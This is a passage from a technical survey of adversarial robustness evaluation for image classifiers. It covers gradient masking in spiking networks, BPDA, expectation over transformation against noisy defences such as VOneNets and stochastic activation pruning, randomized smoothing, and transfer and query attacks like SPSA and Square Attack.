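FGSM with only the training surrogate overstated the network's accuracy by 11 points compared with FGSM using the full set of surrogates. No single surrogate came close to the combined result, so different surrogates must succeed on different images. The identity works well for JPEG compression but is almost useless here because it doesn't depend on how close each neuron is to firing.

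Some robustness survived the stronger attacks. Schmolli and colleagues also built a spiking network from an adversarially trained conventional one, and it kept 26.1% accuracy under ten-step PGD with every surrogate. Square Attack with 5,000 queries left accuracy at 36.3%, so the combined gradients guided the attack better than queries alone.

An attacker can also fit the surrogate to the network. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* measures how widely the membrane potentials vary in each layer and uses a bell curve of that width, centred slightly above the threshold, as the surrogate. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the success rate of PGD at 8/255 rose from 28% with the training surrogate to 62% with the fitted one. The network was the same in both tests, so the training surrogate had missed more than half of the attacks that succeeded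 with the fitted one.

In a separate experiment, the same paper compares six surrogates on networks trained with each. For all five networks trained with a standard surrogate, some other surrogate made a stronger attack than the one used in training. On a network that encodes pixels as random spikes, another published attack succeeded slightly more often than the fitted curve, which is a good reason to combine surrogates instead of looking for a single best one.

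### Do sparse gradients make spiking networks robust?

Many spiking networks have input gradients with a large share of zeros, and researchers disagree about whether the zeros make the networks robust. Luu and Luu (2026) argue in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* that they do. Without adversarial training, their spiking ResNet-50 kept 40.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 22.7% for a published defence. The ResNet's clean accuracy was lower, at 73.3% against the defence's 92.7%.

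They cite a theoretical result that a network's vulnerability to adversarial perturbations, relative to random ones, grows with the number of nonzero entries in its gradient. This is reasonable for a linear classifier, whose gradient is its weights. If only a few pixels affect the score, an attacker has fewer small effects to add up.

In a spiking network, however, the nonzero gradient entries come from the surrogate. The true gradient is zero almost everywhere, whether or not the network is robust. A wider surrogate can make many of the zero entries nonzero without moving the decision boundary, so the number of zeros cannot by itself measure robustness.

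Luu and Luu also tested their explanation by changing the pooling layers. Max-pooling passes the gradient only to the largest activity in each group, whereas average pooling shares it among all of them. With average pooling, the gradients of their ResNet-18 had fewer zeros, accuracy under PGD fell from 34.3% to 25.7%, and clean accuracy rose by two points. But average pooling also changes the classifier, so a cleaner test would keep the max-pooling network and use the derivative of average pooling only in the backward pass. If accuracy under attack fell by a similar amount, that would mean the zeros had been masking the gradient.

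Luu and Luu checked that the gradient's length was stable, which rules out some numerical failures but not a badly chosen surrogate. They report no attacks with other surrogates and acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may have influenced their results. Their evidence therefore does not establish that sparse gradients made the networks robust.

A defence in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) has a more plausible mechanism. It constrains the membrane potentials during training, which leaves 40% fewer neurons close to their thresholds, and it adds noise to the neurons. A neuron far from its threshold needs a larger change in its input before it starts or stops firing, so the decision boundary could really move. It also passes back less surrogate gradient, or none if it lies outside the triangle. The paper reports sparser gradients, which is consistent with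 either effect. Repeating the attack with a surrogate fitted to the new potentials would help to distinguish a moved boundary from a weakened gradient.

Other researchers have checked for masking using a list of warning signs from Athalye and colleagues, which includes one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and accuracy that stays high as the attack budget grows. *HIRE-SNN* (2021) used the checklist to argue that masking was not a significant source of its networks' robustness. Zhang, Hu and Min (2025), in *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, report that their defence passes every check. It kept 44.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD when combined with adversarial training.

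A moderately poor surrogate can pass such a checklist, because PGD still beats FGSM and larger budgets still do more damage even when the attack misses many adversarial examples. One item is whether random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Both papers respond that gradient attacks sometimes succeed, which does not answer the question. Zhang and colleagues do not list a second surrogate among their attack settings, so the size of any masking remains unknown.

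A stronger attack that does less damage than a weaker one can be a misleading sign of masked gradients if the attack's objective differs from the reported score. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked a spiking network that finds objects in photographs. Ten-step PGD reduced its average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.528 to 0.042, whereas a stronger version with 100 steps reduced it only to 0.056. They deny that masked gradients were the cause. The attack's objective was to lower the network's confidence in its detections, and the stronger version removed 89% of the detections, compared with 29% for the weaker one. The stronger version was therefore better at its objective, which supports their view on this point.

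### When BPDA fails

A failed BPDA attack may only mean that the substitute was poor. Attacking the spiking VGG-16 with only the identity as the substitute would have left accuracy at 85.8% and made the network look almost immune. A quick check is to take a step along the approximate gradient and see whether the real network's loss rises by roughly the predicted amount. If it often doesn't, the attacker should change the substitute's width or shape before drawing any conclusion.

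Errors also build up when many layers need substitutes. As a rough illustration, if each of 16 layers preserved 90% of the useful signal and the rest were unrelated noise, only about 19% would reach the pixels. Taking more attack steps averages out some of the noise, but it cannot correct an error that points the same way at every step. The problem is worse in a spiking network because the gradient passes through thresholds in every layer at every time step.

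A designer can also choose a layer that no smooth function approximates closely, as Xiao and colleagues intended with k-WTA. The attacker then has to estimate the trend of the loss from the real network's outputs, and attackers broke k-WTA this way.

Sometimes the obstacle to an attack is an accident of the implementation. Defense-GAN replaces each digit with the closest image that its generator, a network trained to produce digits, can make. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect search for the closest image would have returned unchanged. Defense-GAN's imperfect search altered them enough to spoil the attack. The 55% accuracy that remained under BPDA is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since it depends on the search continuing to miss the closest image.

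## Averaging the gradient over a model's randomness

The layers attacked with BPDA always give the same output for the same image, except in the spiking networks that encode pixels as random spikes. Many other brain-inspired layers give varying outputs because their designers add random noise. Neurons in the cortex also respond differently each time an animal sees the same thing, and they are far less consistent than the sensory neurons that supply their input. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuing debate about whether this variability helps the brain.

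Noise makes an attacker's gradient unreliable because each run of the model uses a new random draw. A perturbation fitted to one draw may fail on the draw the model uses to classify the perturbed image.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues attacked randomized defences with expectation over transformation (EOT), which raises the average loss over all the draws instead of the loss on one. If ω stands for the random draw,

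$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[L(x, y; \omega)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\nabla_x L(x, y; \omega)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(x, y; \omega_i).$$

At each step, the attacker runs the current image through the model $k$ times with fresh noise, averages the $k$ gradients and takes one PGD step along the result. *Torchattacks* (2020), an attack library, includes this version of PGD. Running $k$ separate attacks, each with its own noisy gradient, is a poor alternative. Tramèr and colleagues advise against averaging the results of failed attacks, because an iterative attack needs a stable gradient to succeed.

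The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of $k$, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Suppose that the noise in one gradient entry is ten times larger than the entry's true value, and that it follows a normal distribution. The chance of getting the sign right, which is all that L∞ PGD uses, is then:

| Draws averaged | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 10 | 62% |
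| 100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

In practice, ten or twenty draws per step are often enough, because PGD uses new draws at every small step and the errors partly cancel across steps. Forty steps with ten draws each use 400 draws.

To check whether $k$ is large enough, the attacker raises it until robust accuracy stops falling. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) describes doing this against a randomized defence and settling on 20 draws. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, attacked a network with noise in front of every convolutional layer. Ten draws lowered its accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further draws had less and less effect. Averaging did not strengthen the attack on the defence in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), which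 suggests that the defence's noise was hardly masking the gradient.

A plateau shows only that more draws will not improve this particular attack. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested a defence that randomly blurs, crops, recolours and otherwise alters each image. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, the defence had 89.0% accuracy without an attack, 70.8% under standard EOT and 6.3% under their own attack.

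They made three changes. The attack averages the logits over the draws and then takes the difference between the best wrong class and the true one, which gives a less noisy gradient than averaging cross-entropy losses. It gives more weight to the part of the gradient that flows through skip connections. It also uses momentum, which keeps part of the direction from earlier steps and so averages over steps as well as draws. The network's accuracy was 23% under the attack with only momentum and 51% with only the other two changes. The full attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, so a convergence check should vary the number of steps and the loss as well as $k$.

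Averaging also cannot correct an error that is the same in every draw. When Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a similar defence using BPDA with learned substitutes for the transformations, the defence's accuracy was 65.3%. With exact gradients and the same kind of averaging, accuracy fell to 26.1%.

### Hidden boundaries and moved boundaries

Averaging the gradient removes the masking that noise causes, but noise can also change the classifier. If a model decides by averaging over many noisy runs, its decision boundary is that of the averaged output, which can be smoother than the boundary of any single run.

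Suppose a network misclassifies only the images in a thin slab, 0.01 wide, that passes close to a clean image. An attack on the noiseless network can move the image into the slab. If the model then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 across the slab, the image stays inside at most 8% of the time, so the averaged decision is correct and the noise has actually removed the adversarial example. If the misclassified region is instead everything beyond a flat plane, noise pushes an image on the plane to either side equally often, so the averaged boundary does not move.

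In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion using geometry. Noise protects against thin filaments of misclassified images but not against large clumps of them.

Randomized smoothing turns this effect into a guarantee. The model adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the pixels and outputs the class it predicts most often. If an attacker shifts the image by an L2 distance $d$, the distribution of noisy images shifts by $d$ too. When $d$ is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions largely overlap, so any classifier must predict each class about as often on both. If the true class is predicted with probability $p$ before the shift, it is predicted with probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$ afterwards, where Φ is the cumulative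 normal distribution. That stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32. The proof uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate the radius, although the defender has to estimate $p$ from many runs. The guarantee is modest in L∞ terms, since changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74.

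Training with noise also changes the weights the network learns. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that noise gave almost no robustness to adaptive attacks unless the network had also trained with it. The learned weights remain when the noise is switched off, so they can be tested with an exact gradient.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) adds randomness to a trained network. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, took the idea from game theory, where a player facing an informed opponent often does best by acting at random.

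In each layer, SAP draws units $r$ times with replacement, with probabilities $p_j$ proportional to the size of their activations. It sets units that are never drawn to zero and divides the activation of every other unit by its chance of being drawn at least once, $1 - (1 - p_j)^r$. Suppose three units have activations of 6, 3 and 1, and $r$ is 3. Their chances of being drawn at least once are 94%, 66% and 27%, so their outputs when drawn are 6.4, 4.6 and 3.7. The weakest unit's output is therefore either 0 or 3.7 in each run, but its average is 1.

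This scaling keeps every unit's average the same as in the original network, which is why SAP needs no retraining. It also makes SAP unlikely to move the decision boundary. If the later layers were linear, the averaged logits would be exactly those of the original network. Real networks are not linear, but Dhillon and colleagues report that SAP behaves much like the original network when it draws enough units.

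Their CIFAR-10 network had 89.8% accuracy before pruning, and SAP lowered this only slightly. Without SAP, FGSM reduced accuracy to 66.3% when it changed each pixel by one level out of 256, and to 56.4% at two levels. With SAP, the network was more accurate under their attacks. Athalye and colleagues criticized the SAP evaluation for taking only a single gradient step, although the published SAP paper also includes an iterative attack with averaging, which it describes as computationally demanding and noisy.

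Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step of an iterative attack. They also had to fix the exploding gradients caused by dividing by survival probabilities close to zero. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten runs, accuracy at 0.031 was below 10%.

Averaging the gradients leaves out how the image changes each unit's chance of being kept, as it does with random winner-take-all layers, but the attack still succeeded. SAP's apparent robustness came almost entirely from gradient masking.

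### VOneNets

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) compared 30 existing networks. They found a correlation of 0.85 between how well a network predicted the responses of neurons in a macaque's primary visual cortex (V1) and how much accuracy it kept under weak attacks. They then built VOneNets, which replace the first block of an image network with a fixed model of V1.

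The block has three stages:

1. A bank of Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns that respond to edges of a particular orientation and width. Their settings follow distributions measured in primates, and training does not change them.
2. A nonlinearity. Half of the 512 channels model simple cells with a ReLU. The others model complex cells by combining two filters whose stripes are offset, so the response depends little on an edge's exact position.
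3. Noise with a variance equal to the response, as in the spike counts of real neurons, which roughly follow a Poisson distribution.

Before adding the noise, the block scales its responses to match the number of spikes that V1 neurons fire in 25 milliseconds, about 0.324 on average. At that level, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, which is larger than the response itself.

If $z$ is a unit's scaled response and $\xi$ is a standard normal draw, the noisy output is $z + \sqrt{z}\,\xi$. Its derivative with respect to $z$ is $1 + \xi/(2\sqrt{z})$. At $z = 0.324$, this factor averages 1 but is negative in about 13% of draws, which reverses the sign of the gradient through the unit. Averaging ten draws reduces the factor's standard deviation from 0.88 to 0.28, making a negative value very rare. The noise also changes the derivatives of later layers, so the whole gradient is less reliable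 than this one factor.

Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every PGD step. Across several small budgets in three norms, mean ImageNet accuracy under attack was 51.1% for a VOneNet based on ResNet-50 and 16.4% for the ordinary ResNet-50. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 52.3%, but its clean accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 71.7% for the VOneNet. More attack steps lowered the VOneNet's accuracy further, and large enough budgets reduced it to zero, so its gradients were at least partly usable.

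Most of the gain depends on the noise. A VOneNet trained and tested without it lost 30.6 points and was only about four points better than the ordinary network. But adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the VOneNet's combined improvement on attacks and common corruptions.

The most useful experiment trained a VOneNet with noise, then switched the noise off for both the attack and the test. More than half of the robustness gain remained. Random gradients cannot explain that part, because the attacked network was deterministic. This is good evidence that training with noise moved the decision boundary, at least at the attack budgets tested. The rest of the gain could come from smoothing, from gradient masking that remained after averaging the gradient over ten noise draws, or from both.

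Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, looked for the mechanism inside the networks. A noisy network represents one image as a cloud of possible responses. The researchers found that the clouds for clean and attacked images overlap when the attack is small. Later layers then cannot reliably respond to the difference between the images, which is also the reasoning behind randomized smoothing. Adversarially trained networks instead kept the responses to nearby images close together from layer to layer.

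A variant with plain Gaussian noise of matching strength performed about as well as the original, so the overlap does not require realistic neurons. Noise in a model of the inner ear also made a word-recognition network more robust, and part of that benefit again remained when the noise was on only during training. Dapello, Feather and colleagues made many of the perturbed images with single FGSM steps, which is a weakness because a stronger attack might separate the clouds further at the same perturbation budget.

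### A re-test at the standard budget

The largest L∞ budget in the VOneNet results was 1/255. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a small convolutional network behind the V1 block. They also replaced the block with a scattering transform, a fixed cascade of wavelet filters not based on measurements of neurons, followed by plain Gaussian noise. They used a 20-step PGD attack that averaged ten gradients at each step, and the version of AutoAttack intended for randomized models.

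| Accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 filters, neuron-like noise | 58.66 | 9.47 | 27.57 |
| V1 filters, Gaussian noise (0.35) | 63.01 | 0.01 | 7.22 |
| V1 filters, no noise | 64.42 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Random filters, neuron-like noise | 68.26 | 0.07 | 11.26 |
| Wavelets, Gaussian noise (0.2) | 46.12 | 24.84 | 39.88 |
| Wavelets, Gaussian noise (0.15) | 50.83 | 24.03 | 41.43 |
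| Wavelets, no noise | 76.44 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial training | 58.07 | 31.49 | 26.18 |

Su and Kempe call the robustness of the V1 models "only slight, though genuine and non-zero". The wavelets were much more robust, but like the V1 filters, they needed the noise.

AutoAttack should lower accuracy at least as much as PGD, and it does for all three networks without noise. For every noisy network, it lowers accuracy less. The difference can be large, as with the random-filter network, which has 11.26% accuracy under AutoAttack and almost 0% under PGD. The AutoAttack figures for noisy networks therefore overstate robustness, and PGD gives a tighter upper limit on accuracy under attack.

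The likely cause is AutoAttack's stopping rule. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) explains that AutoAttack accepts an adversarial image as soon as the model misclassifies it once. This is reasonable for a deterministic network, but a noisy network that misclassifies an image in 20% of runs will make at least one mistake in ten checks 89% of the time. AutoAttack then stops, even though the network would classify the image correctly in 80% of later runs. The paper instead evaluates each candidate 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues saw the same weakness when testing their CIFAR-10 defence, which kept 61.1% accuracy under AutoAttack with averaging but 33.8% under standard EOT.

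This changes two of the conclusions. Su and Kempe relied on AutoAttack to confirm that the robustness was genuine, but under PGD the V1 model's accuracy is 9.47%, slightly less than the 10% a classifier would get by giving every image the same label. The wavelets also seem to beat adversarial training under AutoAttack, by 41.43% to 26.18%, but if we take the lower figure for each network, the best wavelet model has 24.84% and adversarial training 26.18%. The wavelets still clearly beat the V1 filters, though a search with more draws and steps could lower both models' accuracy.

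The two sets of VOneNet results are compatible. Noise can hide a perturbation of 1/1020 or 1/255 from the later layers, but one of 8/255 is at least eight times as large and can move the response outside the range that noise produces. The networks and images also differed, so perturbation size may not be the only reason the results differ.

### Newer noisy front ends

Dapello and colleagues suggested extending their block with divisive normalization and with models of the retina and the brain area that relays its signals to the cortex. Piper and colleagues built front ends of this kind. In 2025, Mohammed and colleagues combined normalization with noise, but they reported no attack that used averaged gradients.

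Stalder and colleagues, who also cite noise in early vision as an inspiration, ran such an attack on a simpler front end. It adds Gaussian noise to the pixels and then applies a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour and so smooths an image without blurring its edges. Without adversarial training, the results on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 were:

| Accuracy (%) | No attack | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
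|---|---|---|---|
| No front end | 74.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Filter only | 69.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Noise only | 68.5 | 25.5 | 12.0 |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9 | 36.5 | 18.9 |

Averaging the gradient removes about half of the apparent robustness in both noisy models. Up to 12.0% and 18.9% remain, and some of that is probably real.

Stalder and colleagues also put the front end before large adversarially trained networks. Their best model had 74.32% accuracy under standard AutoAttack, against 73.71% for the best earlier model without post-processing. With averaging, its accuracy fell to 73.00%, which erased that lead, and AutoAttack's stopping rule may inflate even this figure. The front end helped a smaller network more, raising its accuracy from 64.40% to 70.9% with averaging. They also built an attack that leaves out the noise and targets the filtered image directly. The front end still helped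 under this attack, but its advantage at large budgets shrank. They attribute the difference to gradient masking by the filter.

Preble and colleagues tested whether the shape of the noise matters. They recorded how an attack changed the activations of a small network's second convolutional layer, then injected noise that was strongest in those directions and retrained the later layers. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, at a budget of 0.16:

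| Accuracy (%) | AutoAttack's cross-entropy PGD or a close variant | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 6 |
| Equal, independent noise | 4 | 59 |
| Independent noise, scaled per unit | 8 | 71 |
| Correlated noise | 33 | 75 |

Correlated noise does 25 points better than scaled independent noise under the gradient attack, but only four points better under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. We would expect this if the correlations mainly disrupted the gradient, though noise also interferes with Square Attack by making the scores unreliable. Preble and colleagues do not mention averaging gradients when they describe the attacks. Correlated noise derived from motion blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 30% to 64%, and masking cannot explain that gain because the blur was produced without gradients. Preble and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training protects better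 against attacks, with 74% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1 compared with 57% for their noise.

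## Transfer and query attacks

Transfer and query attacks do not use the target network's gradient, so they don't need to repair it by replacing a backward pass or averaging over noise. A transfer attack makes adversarial examples using another network and tries them on the target, while a query attack searches for them using only the target's outputs. If either finds adversarial examples that a well-run gradient attack missed, the target's gradients are masked.

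### Why a less informed attacker can do better

An attacker with full knowledge of a network can run any attack that an outsider can, so the best full-knowledge attack must find at least as many adversarial examples. *Beware the Black-Box* notes that cryptographers rely on this ordering to infer that a system that resists the better-informed attacker also resists the other. But the ordering holds for the best possible attacks, not necessarily for a particular one such as PGD. PGD uses only the gradient, so it can do worse than a search that doesn't use gradients when the gradient is unreliable.

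Suppose PGD leaves a network with 60% accuracy, and a query attack with the same perturbation budget and images leaves 35%. The true robust accuracy on those images is at most 35%, so PGD overstated it by at least 25 points. Before attributing the gap to a layer, the evaluator should rule out mistakes such as running PGD for too few steps or using code that discards successful adversarial examples. PGD normally lowers accuracy more than the query attack when a network has good gradients, but this can also happen when masking is only partial or the query attack is weak.

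Tramèr and colleagues give a simple case in which a query attack is stronger than a gradient attack. If an undefended network's logits are rounded to very finely spaced levels, the gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, so PGD fails. An attacker can still estimate the slope by comparing two points whose outputs differ by several levels. They argue that the k-WTA paper overlooked such cases by assuming that gradient attacks are always stronger.

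### How gradient similarity predicts transfer

The success of a transfer attack depends on how similar the two networks are. Let $g_s$ be the input gradient of the source network, where the attacker makes the adversarial examples, and $g_t$ that of the target. A perturbation of L2 length ε along $g_s$ raises the target's loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_t \approx \varepsilon\, \lVert g_t \rVert_2\, \cos(g_s, g_t).$$

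An attack that follows the target's own gradient has a cosine of 1 with that gradient. At a cosine of 0.1, the attack needs a perturbation about ten times as large for the same first-order effect. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, measured both similarity and transfer on ImageNet-style photographs. They used a coarser version of the cosine, which first reduces each gradient entry to +1, −1 or, if it is very small, 0. Similarity was close to zero whenever at least one of the two networks had ordinary training. It was consistently positive between adversarially trained networks, even those with different architectures, and the success of PGD examples, measured relative to a direct attack on the target, followed the same pattern.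 With an L∞ budget of 4/255, the raw success rates were:

| Source of the PGD examples | Target | Images fooled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Three other ordinary networks (average) | 2.8 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.4 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.6 |
| Adversarially trained networks | One another (average) | 5.8 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Itself | 32.2 |

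Even between similar networks, transfer attacks find only a fraction of the adversarial examples that a direct attack finds. The results for the two ResNet-50s also show that a shared architecture is not enough for attacks to transfer well.

Neither similarity measure is reliable on a network with masked gradients. If the gradient points the wrong way, the cosine may be low even though the two decision boundaries are almost identical. Gradient rescaling can also distort the coarse version, because its cut-off for "very small" is a fixed number. If a layer shrinks every entry below the cut-off, the result is a map of zeros, to which Wang and colleagues assign a similarity of zero. It is more reliable to move an image along the source's gradient and measure how much the target's loss rises.

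### The best source is a near copy of the target

To test a suspect layer, the attacker should keep the network and its weights the same and change only that layer. Brendel and Bethge did this by lowering the gain of the saturated sigmoids. For binary-weight networks, even attacks transferred from a full-precision network worked better than attacks using the networks' own gradients.

Sometimes the attacker can delete the layer. Tramèr and colleagues also broke a defence based on error-correcting codes by removing the function $\log(\exp(y))$, which the defence applied to its outputs. Mathematically this function returns $y$ unchanged, but on a computer it makes the gradients unstable.

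For k-WTA, the natural source for a transfer attack is a less sparse copy of the model. Keeping 20% of the units instead of 10% makes the jumps smaller, so PGD should work better on the copy. Tramèr and colleagues leave this as an exercise, by analogy with an earlier attack on stochastic activation pruning. Xiao and colleagues had to train at 20% before they could reach 10%, so their own procedure already produces a suitable source. The attacker should first check that the copy still agrees with the original on clean images, because the extra active units can disrupt later layers and change the copy's decisions.

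BPDA is based on similar reasoning, and Tramèr and colleagues describe it as an instance of this kind of transfer. Unlike BPDA, a plain transfer attack tests the real network only at the end, so it cannot use that network's outputs to adjust the perturbation during the attack.

Wang and colleagues' experiments on purifiers, which clean up an image before an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies it, show how much a transfer attack depends on its source model. One target was DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. PGD on the bare classifier fooled the complete system on only 6.0% of images. The rate rose to 7.4% when the source classifier had a simple averaging filter in front of it, and to 63.6% when it had a diffusion purifier that needs less computation than DiffPure, with just three denoising steps. The classifier was the same every time, so nearly all of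 the improvement came from using a front end that behaved more like DiffPure.

### Why independently trained sources are weak

Many papers instead use a separately trained network as the source of adversarial examples. Xiao and colleagues did this for k-WTA and called it the strongest attack available without access to the target. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same architecture but different starting weights can represent images very differently. Examples made on one often need a much larger perturbation to fool the other.

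One rule of thumb is that the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. If a paper claims 45%, a transfer attack would have to fool more than 55% of the images to contradict it. The claimed accuracies of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 are often below 50%, as are those of many defences with suspect layers. The rule is meant for attacks built on source networks that differ substantially from the target, since attacks built on near copies can succeed far more often. It also depends on the perturbation budget, because a large enough perturbation damages an image for any network.

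*Between-Class Adversarial Training for Improving Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification* (2023) uses transfer attacks from an undefended network to argue that its defence's robustness does not come from obfuscated gradients. It reasons that a network without masking should be more accurate under transfer than under direct attack. That is true, but a partly masked network would usually pass this test too. In the table above, examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained one on 0.4% of images, against 32.2% for a direct attack. Masking would have had to reduce the direct attack's success rate below 0.4% for the test to detect it.

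### Training a substitute on the target's labels

An attacker without the weights can train a better source by copying the target's decisions. In *Beware the Black-Box*, the attacker knows some or all of the training images and can ask the defence for a label, but sees no scores, weights or architecture. The attack works as follows:

1. Ask the defence to label the images.
2. Train a small ReLU network, the substitute, on those labels.
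3. Shift every pixel of each image by 0.1 according to the sign of the substitute's gradient, and add the results to the set.
4. Repeat for four rounds, then make adversarial examples on the substitute and submit them to the defence.

The set doubles between rounds, so an attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has 400,000 labelled images by the last one.

The study tested nine defences, each without adversarial training. The published version gives the L∞ budgets as 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST, so the CIFAR-10 budget is well above the usual 0.031. The most effective examples came from MIM, a version of PGD with momentum. For k-WTA on CIFAR-10, the results were:

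| Labels used to train the substitute | Share of training images known | Undefended network, accuracy (%) | k-WTA, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 100% | 38.4 | 38.5 |
| Defence's labels | 1% | 79.3 | 77.5 |
| Defence's labels | 25% | 59.7 | 33.9 |
| Defence's labels | 50% | 42.6 | 18.5 |
| Defence's labels | 100% | 25.9 | 13.5 |

k-WTA gave no protection here, and with enough data it did considerably worse than no defence. *Beware the Black-Box* puts the difference down to k-WTA's slightly lower clean accuracy, but that was only about five points lower, too little to explain gaps of 12 to 26 points. Tramèr and colleagues had suspected that k-WTA's jumps might create new adversarial examples in regions where an ordinary network is confident and correct. That could explain the gap, though nobody has tested it on these networks.

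Training the substitute on the defence's own labels made the attack much stronger. On Fashion-MNIST, with all the training images, k-WTA kept 36.3% accuracy when the substitute learned from the original labels and 6.3% when it learned from k-WTA's labels.

Transfer success also depends on how the attacker makes the examples. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same substitute left k-WTA with 95.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the undefended network with 98.6%. The attack makes minimal perturbations, so its images end just past the substitute's decision boundary, and a network with a slightly different boundary can still classify them correctly. A transfer attack should use its whole perturbation budget to push the images well past the boundary.

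Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 points on each dataset. One exception on CIFAR-10 was The Odds are Odd, which adds noise to an image and flags it as adversarial if the logits change suspiciously. It gained 31.9 points over no defence and resisted 57.8% of the MIM examples. Tramèr and colleagues, using full knowledge of the method and a smaller budget of 8/255, fooled it every time without triggering detection. The transfer result alone therefore overstated the defence's robustness.

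The undefended network's results also show that transfer attacks can make a network look more robust than it is. The strongest transfer attack left it with 25.9% accuracy, although gradient attacks reduce similar networks to about zero at smaller perturbation budgets. The study ran no gradient attack on its k-WTA network, so the table shows only that k-WTA failed to protect the network, not how much gradient masking there was.

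### SPSA

Query attacks avoid the problem of choosing a source by working on the target itself. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) estimates the gradient from pairs of losses, as the formula for k-WTA's smoothed loss does, but it shifts the image by random signs instead of normally distributed noise. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, write the estimate as

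$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{L(x + \alpha\Delta_j) - L(x - \alpha\Delta_j)}{2\alpha}\,\Delta_j.$$

Each $\Delta_j$ is a list of random signs, one per pixel value, and α is the size of the shift. The attacker averages over $m$ pairs, then takes an ordinary PGD step.

A two-pixel example shows why this works. If the true gradient is (3, 1), the signs (1, 1) give a slope of 4 and an estimate of (4, 4). The signs (1, −1) give a slope of 2 and an estimate of (2, −2). The average of the two estimates is the true gradient.

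Real images need many more pairs. On a smooth loss, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly $\sqrt{m/(m+d)}$ for $m$ pairs and $d$ pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, 100 pairs give a cosine of about 0.18. Using 1,000 pairs raises it to about 0.50 but requires 2,000 queries per step.

SPSA needs a loss that changes measurably over a distance α. If the softmax has saturated and the loss has rounded to zero at both points, the difference is zero and the attack stops. An outsider who sees only probabilities may be unable to continue, but an evaluator who owns the network can compute the loss from the logits. Rounded outputs require a larger α, so that the outputs at the two points round to different values. Randomness adds noise to both losses, so the attacker has to average over many more pairs.

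### Square Attack

AutoAttack's Square Attack estimates no gradient at all. In its L∞ version, it starts by adding vertical stripes to the image, each changing a colour channel by plus or minus the full budget. It then repeats a simple trial:

1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. Reset the perturbation inside it to plus or minus the full budget, with one random sign per colour channel.
3. Query the network and keep the change only if the margin falls.

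The squares shrink during the search, so the changes are large at first and smaller later. AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries per image by default.

The attack needs scores precise enough to show whether a trial change helped. If rounding makes the scores identical, no trial registers as an improvement and the search cannot progress. If the network's output is random, one lucky score can make a useless change look excellent, and the attack then rejects later changes that really help because they do not beat that score.

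### Label-only attacks

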